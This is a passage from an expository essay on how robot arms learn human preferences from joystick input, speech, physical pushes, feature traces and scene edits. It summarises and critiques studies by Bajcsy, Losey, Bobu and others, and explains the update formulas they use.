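The combined system was slightly slower than the joystick alone, but people rated it as quicker, perhaps because they spoke or steered only 56.5% of the time. They also found it easier and were more willing to use it again, but gave it lower scores for trust and for doing what they wanted. So the conflict between help and control persisted in 2026, with a far more capable robot.

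Song and colleagues attribute the low score for speech alone mainly to the robot's imprecision, rather than to the limits of spoken instructions. The model usually identified the task correctly, but the robot then fumbled the grasp. In one trial, the person opened the drawer and gave a clear instruction, "put the grape in the drawer", but the arm stayed at the drawer until she pulled it back with the joystick.

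The same goes for the older experiments. With three equally likely objects, the robot lacks about 1.6 bits of information, and the word "cup" would supply all of it. None of these preferences was hard to put into words, since the experimenters had assigned the targets and CASPER says its guess out loud. The joystick's advantage is that it gives continuous input. The person doesn't have to stop and speak, the robot can use every small movement as it happens, and if she changes her mind halfway she can steer somewhere else. The 2015 study shows that a robot using this input can reach the target faster than blending allows. It didn't include a spoken condition, and with a robot that can finish the grasp alone, naming the object might well be faster still.

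Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CASPER can represent only an action and an object, and doesn't yet support "precise motion paths, styles, or expressive behaviors". These are the preferences a person might struggle to put into words.

### What the device lets people show

The device a person uses also limits how they can move. Dragan and colleagues tried teaching people to make their intentions more obvious by showing them the robot's guess and its confidence while they practised. People learned to exaggerate, swinging wide to the left when they wanted the object on the left. The training raised the average score only from 0.19 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 for a confident wrong prediction to 1 for a confident right one. The robot's arm bends differently from a human arm, so people found it hard to make it exaggerate as they intended. With a simulated robot built like a person, the score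 rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Each version had only four participants, but the comparison suggests that people knew what they wanted to convey and that the equipment made it hard to convey.

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, compared three ways of teaching a robot arm: guiding it by hand, using a gamepad, and moving a hand in the air above a sensor. Eight people taught the arm to pick up a peg, touch a point with a probe and wrap a cable. They gave demonstrations, not corrections. The robot then replayed each of the 168 recordings, usually at least three times, and the researchers counted how often it succeeded.

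| | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guiding | 88.0%, 17 seconds | 83.0%, 20 seconds | 58.1%, 24 seconds |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26 seconds | 80.3%, 39 seconds | 53.1%, 65 seconds |
| Gestures | 92.7%, 38 seconds | 72.2%, 42 seconds | 48.8%, 75 seconds |

The times are average lengths of the demonstrations. The joystick did best with the peg, which mostly involves moving straight down and closing the gripper. It was comparatively slow when people had to turn the gripper as well as move it, because they had to split one motion into separate commands and think about which button to press. Gesture control worked less well when the sensor lost track of the hand, and people complained that they couldn't rotate the gripper as they wanted. Slips and poor alignment caused most of the failed replays, and misunderstandings of the task caused few.

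With eight people and one robot, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the shapes of the paths matter for inferring preferences. The joystick paths were segmented, and a robot that treated them as preferences might infer that the person likes the arm to move in one direction at a time, when she was only coping with a gamepad. Dragan and Srinivasa had already noticed that some users steer like this while others head straight for the object, and they proposed adjusting the cost function to each user. That would improve the guesses about the target, but the adjusted costs would describe how someone handles a joystick, which may not be how she wants the robot to move.

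Hand-guiding avoids the buttons, and all the participants found it the easiest method. But Vanc and colleagues observe that people have to keep track of the whole arm, not just the gripper. People can easily put the gripper in the right place but leave the rest of the arm in a position that makes the next part of the task harder.

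## Pushing a robot arm that carries a cup

People don't have to manage the whole arm when they only correct a robot that is already moving. Bajcsy and colleagues begin their 2017 paper with a robot bringing someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. It carries the mug high enough that a slip would break it, so the person pushes the arm down. This robot is given the mug's destination, which the robots in the joystick experiments had to infer. It has to infer how the person wants the mug carried, which people might find harder to put into words than the destination.

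### An arm that gives way and comes back

Most robot arms would give way to the push and then lift the mug again as soon as the person let go. Under Hogan's impedance control, still the most common way of handling physical contact, each joint's motor applies a torque that depends on how far the joint is from its plan:

torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

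K is the stiffness of an imaginary spring that pulls the joint back towards its planned position, and B is the damping that stops the joint from bouncing. The designer chooses both. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set K to 35 newton-metres per radian on a wrist device. To hold a joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from its planned position, a person had to keep applying 3.5 newton-metres.

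A springy arm is safer to stand next to than a rigid one, and it recovers well from an accidental bump. But the formula treats a deliberate push as another bump, because the planned position never changes.

Losey and O'Malley let the push change the plan as well. Their robot bent the next stretch of its path in the direction of the push, then rejoined the original path. Ten people tested it by holding a handle that moved a cursor around a circle on a screen. The robot's path ran straight through two obstacles, and people had to push the cursor around them. They pushed 57.9% of the time with ordinary impedance control and 20.8% of the time when the path could bend, and the average torque fell from 4.64 to 2.25 newton-metres. With the bending path, they hit the obstacles slightly more often and followed the rest of the circle slightly less closely, but neither difference was statistically significant.

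The bend lasted only 1.25 seconds, and a lap took about 6.3 seconds. So on every lap the robot headed for the same two obstacles, and people had to push it away again. Their pushes could change where it went next, but it never learned to avoid obstacles.

### Guessing the intended path

Bajcsy and colleagues combined both methods with a third step. Their robot follows its plan using impedance control. When someone pushes it, the robot works out how the push would bend the path, then uses the bent path as evidence about the person's reward function and makes a new plan.

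Because the robot can't observe the weights, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, like the problem in the joystick experiments. The hidden information is now a set of numbers that could take any value, rather than which of a few objects the person wanted. Solving the problem exactly would take far too long for an arm that has to react while someone is pushing it.

The robot therefore takes three shortcuts. As in hindsight optimisation, it plans as if it will know the weights after its next step. It also keeps only the most probable set of weights, whereas the robot in the earlier cup example kept a probability for each possible owner. Finally, it converts the push into a complete path, because a path is much easier to score than a momentary force.

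Zhang and Dragan (2018) point out in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* that when a person pushes the arm, the robot never sees the path she has in mind. It sees one changed point and has to guess the rest. Suppose the path has seven waypoints, with the start and the goal fixed, and the person pushes the fourth one down by 12 cm. The robot could assume she wanted to move only that waypoint, or it could spread the change along the path.

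| Waypoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pushed point moves | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 12 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| The change spreads | 0 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm | 12 cm | 8 cm | 4 cm | 0 cm |

In the first version the mug drops suddenly and jumps back up, which nobody carrying coffee would want. Bajcsy and colleagues use the second approach, with a formula from Losey and O'Malley's work:

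intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

The push is a list with the person's force at the current moment and zeros everywhere else. A⁻¹ is a grid of numbers that spreads the force over neighbouring waypoints, and μ sets how far the path bends for a given force. The spread in the table comes from choosing the new path whose velocities differ least from those of the old one. Other choices of A give rounder or narrower bends, so the designer's choice partly determines how the robot interprets the push.

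Zhang and Dragan tested the two versions with 26 students, who watched a robot's planned path and then moved one waypoint by hand. The students said the spread version better matched what they had in mind and made the robot's response easier to anticipate. It also brought the robot closer to the right behaviour, but in simulated scenes crowded with objects, a wide spread could backfire by changing parts of the path that were already fine.

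Another of their results bears on whether people can show more than they can explain. Zhang and Dragan told some students to correct the robot's path at the point furthest from the ideal one, and let the others correct it at any point that made sense to them. Those who chose freely taught the robot better, yet they gave the corrected paths lower ratings for matching what they had in mind. They seem to have chosen better points than the experimenters' rule specified, without realising it. The difference was only just statistically reliable, and each group had about 13 people, so it is a hint at most.

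### Turning the path into new weights

Once the robot has a guess at the intended path, it asks how probable that path would be for a person with particular weights. The noisily rational model gives the answer, which Losey and colleagues simplify to:

probability ≈ exp(reward of intended path − reward of planned path − λ × (size of the change)²)

The probability is higher if the intended path improves more on the plan, and lower if the person had to push further to get it. λ sets how much the effort counts. The exact formula would divide by a sum over every path the person could have wanted, but the robot can't calculate that in time, so it compares the intended path only with its own plan.

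Under the simplified formula, if a push brings the mug closer to the table, a larger weight on closeness always explains the push better, so a weight of 10 explains it better than 1, and 100 better than 10. The exact formula would rule out very high weights, because someone who cared that much about closeness would have pushed the mug further down.

To stop the weights from running away, the robot starts with a prior, which makes weights less probable the further they are from its starting values. A number called α sets how strict the prior is, with a small α keeping the weights close to where they began. The robot then looks for the weights that maximise:

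(reward of intended path − reward of planned path) − (change in weights)² ÷ 2α

The effort penalty has dropped out because it is the same whatever the weights are. The expression reaches its maximum where its slope is zero, which gives the update rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the intended trajectory − features of the planned one)

Suppose the robot scores closeness to the table from 0 to 1. Its planned path scores 0.3, the push implies a path that scores 0.7, and α is 0.5. The robot chooses the new weight w that maximises 0.4 × w − (w − w₀)², where w₀ is the old weight. This expression peaks when w is 0.2 higher than w₀. The update rule gives the same increase directly, since 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2. If the old weight was 0, the new one is 0.2, and the robot uses it to replan the whole path.

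The new plan might have a closeness of 0.5. If the person pushes it to 0.7 again, the weight rises by only another 0.1. Once the plan reaches 0.7 by itself, she has no reason to push, and the weight stops changing.

A real robot repeats this calculation at every time step during a push and counts each step as separate evidence, so a long push changes the weights more than a short one. A hard push also changes them more than a gentle one, because it bends the path further. If two people want the mug at the same height but one is much stronger, the robot will give closeness a higher weight after the stronger person's first push. Further corrections can even this out.

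The person also gets some information back through her hand. Losey and colleagues have the robot replan the whole path from its starting point, although planning from the arm's current position would be quicker. If the arm is away from the new path, it still resists, so she can feel whether the plan has changed enough or needs another push. With a spoken instruction, she couldn't tell until the robot moved or replied.

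Jain, Sharma and colleagues had already used this update rule in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), with one moved waypoint in place of the bent path. Bajcsy and colleagues added a derivation from an explicit model of why people push.

The shortcuts worsened the robot's behaviour surprisingly little in a simple simulation. Losey and colleagues compared their fast method with a fuller one that kept a probability for each of two possible weights and used both to plan. When the simulated person pushed as the model assumes, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the fuller one, on a normalised scale. But the robot was a point moving in two dimensions, because the fuller method would have been too slow for anything more complicated.

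### Why weights carry over to the rest of the task

Changing a weight after a push affects the score of every path the robot could take, while bending the path changes only the motion near the push. If someone pushes the robot away from one obstacle, the weight on distance from obstacles goes up, and the robot also stays farther from the next one. If they push the cup closer to one table, the robot will also carry it closer to the next table.

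Losey and colleagues tested the difference in a simulation of a robot carrying coffee over a laptop. A simulated person pushed the robot whenever it strayed too far from the path she wanted. After four corrections, the robot that learned weights went around the laptop and followed her preferred path by itself. A robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from her.

The robot can also generalise too far. Suppose the owner pushes the cup away from a laptop only because the laptop is open. If the robot's feature is distance from laptops, it will also detour around closed ones, and she will have to push it back. She could have prevented this by saying something like "only when it's open", as long as the robot could tell open laptops from closed ones. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open how and when a robot should apply the weights it has learned to a new task.

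Pushing can't teach the robot preferences about timing, such as wanting it to slow down, because a push bends the path without changing how long the task takes. Words work better for this, since almost anyone can say "slower". Both the 2017 and the 2021 papers say that timing preferences would need a different approach.

### Ten people and three tasks

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley. All had technical backgrounds, but none had used this robot, an arm with seven joints. In each task the arm took 15 seconds to carry a cup from one place to another. It started with the wrong weights, so it tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and moved it over a laptop in the third.

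Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used impedance control alone and couldn't learn. With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. According to the researchers' analysis, each of these differences would arise by chance less than 0.01% of the time. The analysis appears to count all 120 runs separately, though they came from only ten people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Still, effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

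After finishing the tasks with each robot, people rated it from 1 to 7, with higher scores being better.

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the person wanted the task done | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort from the person | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The score for understanding combines four questions, including whether the robot had learned from the person's corrections. A robot that ignores corrections was bound to score badly on that question. The comparison shows that learning from pushes is better than not learning from them, which is useful for anyone building a robot arm, but it can't show that pushing is better than another way of telling the robot the same thing.

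Predictability was the exception, as people found the two robots about equally easy to anticipate. Their answers to a second question, about whether the robot's responses were surprising, didn't differ reliably either. One participant thought the learning robot could "quickly figure out what I cared about", while another said that a hard enough push made it seem to "fall into another mode". A spring is easy to understand because it always does the same thing, but the learning robot changes its plan for reasons the person can't see, so she has to infer from its next movements what it has learned.

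People also did slightly better with impedance control on their second attempt at each task, but not with the learning robot. Losey and colleagues suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to. In the joystick study, people who got their target faster didn't necessarily like the system more. In this study, people clearly preferred the learning robot, perhaps because it did what they had just asked for and left them less to do.

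### Preferences chosen by the experimenters

Bajcsy and colleagues chose the objective for each task in this study, rather than letting people teach the robot their own preferences. They explain that each person might have a different objective for the same task, and that researchers have no direct access to it. Before each task, they showed people the robot's original motion and the motion it should have made, then told them to get the robot to make the second motion with as little pushing as possible.

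The preference therefore existed as a weight on a named feature before anyone touched the arm. People saw the motion that the weight produced, but not the weight, and their pushes brought the robot's behaviour closer to that motion. This is a real achievement, because the robot had to estimate a number from pushes that people made from memory. But the experiment tested whether pushes can convey a preference, not whether people hold preferences they can't state. The researchers had no trouble stating these: keep the cup upright, keep it close to the table, keep it away from the laptop.

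The robot also had only one number to learn in each task, because the designers had given it the relevant feature and fixed the weight on velocity. A person could have set that number with a slider marked "closeness to table". The study didn't include a slider or a spoken instruction, so we can't tell whether either would have been quicker than pushing. In a second study by the same group, the robot had more than one weight to learn, but the researchers again chose the target.

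Zhang and Dragan's mathematical model assumes that the user implicitly knows the right weights but can't write them down. That may well be true, given how badly the stockbrokers and psychologists in earlier studies estimated their own weights, but the experiment with 26 students doesn't test it. The students received three written aims (keep the cup close to the table, over the table and away from the laptop) and then saw the ideal path. They lacked only the exact balance between the aims, which the researchers had also chosen.

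Zhang and Dragan acknowledge this, saying that their design gives up "the external validity of having real preferences" for a more objective measure. Suppose someone with her own preferences stops pushing when the mug is 15 cm above the table. She may have wanted exactly 15 cm, or she may have grown tired or decided that it was good enough. If the researchers choose the path, they can measure how far the robot is from it. Everyone also faces the same problem, so the researchers can compare two robots with as few as ten people. This is a sensible way to find out which learning method works better, which is what both groups wanted to know.

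The practice is also common outside research on pushing. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), researchers taught people the rewards in a simple game about a delivery vehicle, with each outcome converted into dollars. They then asked which of two short stretches of driving people preferred, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. For *CRED* (2026), researchers told people that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so, and chose these instructions to define a correct reward function. Merker and colleagues showed participants three trajectories that scored well under the reward function the participants were supposed to teach, then asked them ten questions about which trajectories they preferred. In all of these studies, "preference" partly means how well people remember and apply what the experimenters told them.

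### Letting people decide for themselves

Jain, Sharma and colleagues came closer to studying people's own preferences. Five students trained a two-armed robot called Baxter on ten grocery checkout tasks, such as moving a carton of eggs. The students chose from a ranked list of paths or moved waypoints by hand until they were satisfied. Each task took an average of 5.5 minutes, with about three choices from the list and two corrections by hand. The students made more corrections by hand on the harder tasks, which the researchers attribute to the precision of moving the arm directly.

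Each student then rated, from 1 to 5, the paths they had trained and those other people had trained. If their preferences had been highly personal, they should have liked their own paths much better. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6, but this counts differences in both directions, and two of the five students rated other people's paths higher. Overall, the students rated their own paths 3.8 and other people's about 3.6. Five students are too few to be sure, but they mostly seem to have wanted the same easily stated things, such as keeping eggs upright and close to the counter.

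Jain and colleagues also compared their learning method with a robot that followed hand-written rules. On household tasks, the rules ranked good paths at the top much less reliably, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.85 for the learning method on a measure where 1 is perfect. Their example of a preference that is difficult to specify is that heavy objects shouldn't pass over fragile ones. That preference is easy to state in an ordinary sentence, but in 2016 it was hard to turn into code that worked in every kitchen, with a definition of "fragile" and a trade-off against taking a longer route.

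To test whether pushes convey something that people can't say, researchers would have to let each person watch the robot and decide what she disliked, without giving her a target. She would teach one copy of the robot by pushing and another by talking, then watch both perform a new task without knowing which was which, and choose the one she preferred. Some people should push first and others talk first, because the poster experiment suggests that giving reasons can change what people want.

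For a fair comparison, a person who can push one robot several times should also be able to speak to the other several times, watching the result and adding "a bit lower" until she is satisfied. Otherwise the experiment would compare several pushes with a single sentence. Both robots would also need to start with the same features, or the comparison would depend on which features the designers had given each one.

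Researchers would still need a way to score the results beyond asking people whether they were happy. Wang and Fitzgerald face the same problem, because nobody can observe the values behind a person's corrections. One of their solutions is to test how well a learned score predicts corrections that weren't used to learn it. Repeating the experiment a week later would also help. If a person's pushes differ from her own earlier pushes as much as from a stranger's, she may not have a stable preference for the robot to learn.

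The hardest requirement is that the robot be able to learn features nobody has given it. Under the update rule, it learns only numbers attached to features that an engineer has already named. If a person pushes because of a quality she can't describe, the robot will record that quality as a preference about height or distance, or miss it altogether. If people kept choosing the robot they had taught by pushing, even after every chance to rephrase their instructions, and nobody could describe what made its motion better, that would be good evidence of a preference that words had failed to convey.

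## One push with several possible meanings

A robot can misread a push even when it has every feature it needs. Suppose the owner pushes the arm down to bring her coffee closer to the table, and the push also tilts the cup. The robot can measure the new height and angle precisely, but the measurements don't show whether she meant to change both. She might have tilted the cup by accident, or wanted it to lean away from her sleeve. She might also have settled for an acceptable recovery instead of her ideal path, a possibility Wang and Fitzgerald note. If she had said "lower", the robot would at least know she was talking about the height.

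The basic update rule treats every change a push makes as intended. After this push, the robot would infer that she wants the cup lower and also that she cares less about keeping it upright. Its next plan might carry the coffee at an angle. She would have to push again to straighten the cup, and that push might lift it.

### Learning one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They reduce it by assuming that the person is trying to change only one feature at any moment. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. It chooses the feature again at every time step, so the person can still correct the height and then the angle.

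The table compares the two rules for the push that tilts the cup. Both features range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5, as in the earlier example.

| | Before the push | After the push | Change in weight, all at once | Change in weight, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Uprightness | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0 |

Picking the biggest change is a shortcut for a more careful calculation. If the owner wants the robot to give closeness more weight, her ideal push would change the path as that higher weight would. The robot could predict how changing each weight would alter the path, then pick the weight whose prediction best matched her push. That would take too long while she is pushing, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes the feature it applies to.

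The robot also needs a common scale to compare a change in height with a change in angle. Losey and colleagues adjust all the features to be equally sensitive, but someone has to decide what counts as equal. If uprightness falls to 0 at a tilt of 20 degrees instead of 90, the same small tilt counts for more than four times as much. It might then outweigh the change in height, and the restriction would do more harm than good for that push, because the robot would lower the weight on uprightness and learn nothing about height.

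Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table and didn't mind how close it came to her. When she pushed perfectly, the two rules worked equally well. They then made her pushes noisy, with a tendency to pull the cup towards her body. She had to correct the all-at-once robot at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. Her early pushes had taught the all-at-once robot to come close to her, and she used some of her later ones to undo this.

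If the accidental change is smaller than the intended one, the one-at-a-time rule can remove a steady bias like this one, which averaging over many pushes cannot do. But the test favoured the rule, because this simulated person wanted to change just one feature, as the rule assumes.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. As in the group's first study, the researchers chose the right motion and showed it to participants beforehand. The table shows how one-at-a-time learning did relative to all-at-once learning.

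| | Only the height was wrong | The height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match with the right weights | No clear difference | Better |
| Height of the cup in the final plan | Worse | Better |
| Angle of the cup in the final plan | Better | Better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

One-at-a-time learning was clearly better when people had two things to fix. When they had only the height to fix, it protected the angle, which was already right, but was worse at learning the height. This may be because the one-at-a-time robot learned nothing about height from any push that tilted the cup more than it lowered it. Losey and colleagues suspect that the restriction becomes more useful as the teaching gets more complicated, which may be true, but two tasks aren't enough to establish it.

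People thought the one-at-a-time robot was better at changing what they wanted to change, and they felt less need to undo their own corrections. However, their pushes weren't significantly gentler or shorter, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good overall. The researchers had told everyone which rule the robot was using and how it worked, to reduce the effect of people learning as they went. People without that explanation might push differently.

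### Several pushes that belong together

Sometimes people cause a side effect knowingly, because they plan to fix it with their next push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The owner can push only one arm at a time. When she moves the first arm away from the wet patch, the arms come closer together and squeeze the bag. She then pushes the second arm in the same direction, and the bag recovers its shape.

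A robot that interprets each push separately will conclude from the first one that she doesn't mind squashed groceries. It could instead wait until she has finished and look only at the final path, but then it can't improve during the task. The final path may also be misleading, since the arms may avoid an obstacle in some stretches and hold the bag properly in others, but never do both at once.

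Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of pushes instead. For each reward function the person might have, the robot adds up the rewards of the paths that resulted from her pushes, giving more weight to recent ones, and subtracts a penalty for her effort. It then compares this total with the highest total that anyone with that reward function could have achieved in the same number of pushes:

probability of the pushes ≈ exp(score of the actual pushes) ÷ exp(score of the best possible pushes)

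Comparing the owner's pushes with the best possible ones makes allowance for a squeeze she couldn't avoid. Someone who wants to protect the groceries still has to squeeze the bag briefly, because she can't push both arms at once. Her score might therefore be only 0.2 below the best possible, which gives exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. Someone who didn't care about the groceries would have had no reason to make the second push. For her, the same pushes might score 1.5 below the best possible, which gives exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. If the robot initially considers the two preferences equally likely, it now puts the probability that the owner wants to protect the groceries at about 79%.

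Finding the best possible pushes is slow because the robot has to search over both when and how a person could push. Li and colleagues run this search before the task starts and store the results, so the robot can still learn while people are pushing it.

In a test of the method, nine people each corrected a pair of real robot arms five times. The robot had to choose between three possible reward functions, so guessing would be right a third of the time. It chose correctly 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence of pushes, 53% when it considered only the final path, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it considered each push separately.

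Li and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 people used arrow keys to correct simulated robots in a web browser. The final path was about as informative as the whole sequence of corrections when there was one robot, but much less informative when there was a team of two. So considering the sequence seems to help most when people can't fix everything at once, and it may add less for a single arm carrying a cup.

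The researchers had told people what the robots should prioritise, and the right answer was always one of three options. The preference was also easy to put into words. If the owner had said "mind the bag" as she pushed, the robot might have understood the first push without needing a second. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses language in a similar way, to tell a robot which parts of a demonstration matter.

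### A push that no known feature explains

Both methods assume that the robot already has the right feature and only needs to pick it out. Suppose instead that the robot has a feature for the cup's height but none for its angle. When the owner twists the cup upright, she also moves it slightly up or down. The robot can only learn about height, so it changes the weight it gives to height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the arm's path swings back and forth because the robot keeps changing a weight that didn't need correcting.

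Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. In the noisily rational model, β is the number for how reliably people choose the better option. The robot treats a low value as a sign that its features don't explain what the person did. The person may be acting sensibly, but for a reason the robot can't measure.

To estimate β, the robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. It then compares this with the actual push:

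β = k ÷ [2λ × (size of actual push² − size of gentlest push²)]

k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of her effort. Suppose she can push down or sideways, so k is 2, and λ is 1. Height is the only feature the robot has, and a push of 5 newtons straight down would have lowered the cup as far as it went. If she pushed down with 5 newtons and sideways with 1, the squared size of her push is 26, compared with 25 for the gentlest one, and β is 1. If she pushed sideways with 10 newtons, the squared size is 125 and β is only 0.01. She wasted so much effort, as far as height is concerned, that she was probably trying to do something else.

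The robot still has to decide how low is too low. Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct particular aspects of the arm's motion, one push each, then calculated β with and without the relevant feature. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. The researchers used these recordings to turn any value of β into a probability that a known feature explains the push. Roughly speaking, the update rule then becomes:

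new weight = old weight + α × (confidence that the feature explains the push) × (change in the feature)

At full confidence, the robot learns by the basic rule. At zero confidence, it still gives way to the push but learns nothing from it. Bobu and colleagues calculate the confidence, β, separately for each feature because people often change more than one feature by accident.

In the main study, 12 people corrected an arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β got significantly closer to the right motion than one with a fixed β. When the robot had the right feature, the two did about equally well, so the extra caution didn't seem to hurt performance.

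People also noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for understanding what they wanted or for completing the task. This is expected, because the method only stops the robot from learning something false about the height. Without a feature for the cup's angle, the robot still can't learn how to hold the cup.

In a separate experiment, the robot mistook one preference for another. People guided the arm through the whole task while keeping the coffee away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one of these paths, it became highly confident that the person was protecting the laptop. Its confidence was lower when it considered all 12 demonstrations, because other people's paths went near the laptop.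 Adding features doesn't solve the problem, since a robot with more features can find a plausible explanation for almost anything a person does.

A robot's confidence can also be low when it already has a feature for what people want. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping the cup close to the table. The robot's feature for this added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path by that measure drops straight to the table and then skims along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural, and their demonstrations looked like poor attempts at what the feature described. The robot could identify the preference clearly only by combining all 12 demonstrations. Everyone could have said "close to the table", but the engineers' formula didn't quite match what people meant by it.

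### Teaching a new feature by moving the arm

Once the robot notices that it lacks a feature, it can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have it ask for a new kind of movement called a feature trace. To teach the robot about the laptop, the owner holds the cup right above it, where the problem is worst, then moves the cup away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from different heights. She is showing the robot where the feature is strong and where it is absent, not how to carry coffee, since she would never want a delivery to start above the laptop.

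Bobu and colleagues assume that the feature gets weaker along the trace, so every pair of points provides a comparison. The traces in the main experiment averaged 39 points, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs. To allow for shaky hands, they use the noisily rational formula to calculate the probability that the earlier point in each pair has more of the feature. They train a small neural network on the comparisons to score any arm position between about 1, as at the start of a trace, and 0, as at the end.

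The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero. It returns to the push that it couldn't explain and applies the basic update rule, which can now adjust the new feature's weight. The robot learns what the feature is from the traces and how much it matters from the original push.

Demonstrations can be less informative, partly because they have to convey both at once and partly because a good demonstration never goes over the laptop, so the robot gets no examples of what to avoid. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches in three tasks, using a real robot arm moved by someone who knew how the method worked. The demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 points each compared with 39 for the feature traces. The traces still produced a reward function closer to the right one, however much data the robots had, and better paths.

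The researchers tried to teach the robot six features, including keeping the cup upright, avoiding a laptop whose position changed after training, and avoiding a person, especially the area in front of them. After ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the real ones. The hardest was a rule against hitting two objects that also discouraged passing between them. The robot learned the general shape of that rule but not the details.

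Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three of these features in a simulator, because the pandemic had ruled out using the real arm. They gave ten traces for each feature by dragging a virtual arm with a cursor. The features they taught were much closer in quality to the researchers' own than to random ones. With these features, the robot learned better reward functions than it did from expert demonstrations on a real arm, although the researchers supplied the corrections that set the weights. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found the interface frustrating.

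Because a trace only puts positions in order, the owner doesn't need a name for the feature she is teaching. This makes feature traces the most promising method so far for a preference she can't put into words. If she dislikes something about how the arm approaches her, she might be able to find where the feeling is strongest and move the arm from there until the feeling goes away.

In the experiment, the researchers described each feature to the participants and showed them a picture of it before asking them to teach it. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test whether people can teach features they know only implicitly, as might happen when someone steps in to correct a robot. They also expect trouble with abstract features such as comfort, which people might not know how to show even when they know what is missing. In that case, people could easily name the feature but would struggle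 to demonstrate it through movement.

Bobu and colleagues also had to narrow down what kind of feature the network would look for. They found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on positions and angles together, because it picked up accidental connections between them, so their main results come from networks that received only one or the other. If the owner lowered the cup and tilted it at the same time, the robot could learn only about whichever of the two the researchers had chosen. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. People teach the features one by one and then show the robot how to combine them.

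A robot can also ask about a feature it already has. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who demonstrates carrying coffee several times. She always keeps the cup upright, but her distance from the laptop varies a lot. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy watching the cup. In their model, a feature's effect on her behaviour depends on its weight multiplied by her attention to it. A weight of 1 with an attention of 0.1 leads to the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.1 with an attention of 1, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't help the robot tell which explanation is right.

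Their robot looks for features that vary more than expected if the person were controlling them. It uses a language model to rule out those that nobody is likely to care about, then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations. In simulation and with a real arm, this helped the robot recover the right reward function better than asking about random features or just collecting more data. Merker and colleagues have since used the same idea to direct people's attention when they compare two trajectories. In both cases, the robot names a feature and the person shows how much it matters through movements or choices, so the approach only works for features the robot can name.

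### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Feature traces still leave some ambiguity, because moving an arm changes several things at once. If a mug stands next to the laptop, any trace that leads away from the laptop probably leads away from the mug too. The arm may also get further from the edge of the table, and its joints will bend differently. Ngui and colleagues propose keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person change the scene. The robot replays the same path while she moves the laptop, until she is happy with what the robot is doing. Its path, speed and posture haven't changed, so they can't explain why she is happier.

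Editing the scene also lets her express a preference about two objects, such as "keep the cup away from the laptop". However well she understands her own wishes, she can't show this preference with the arm unless it is holding one of the objects.

Ngui and colleagues collect the edits in extended reality, where people interact with a virtual robot and virtual objects. Holding a cup over a laptop doesn't risk spilling real coffee, and people can also change an object's properties, for example by replacing an empty cup with a full one. The researchers tried two kinds of model. The first, which they call relational, describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. In this description, moving the laptop 20 cm to the left is the same as moving the hand 20 cm to the right, so the model can learn from either. The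 second, a graph model, also includes connections between objects.

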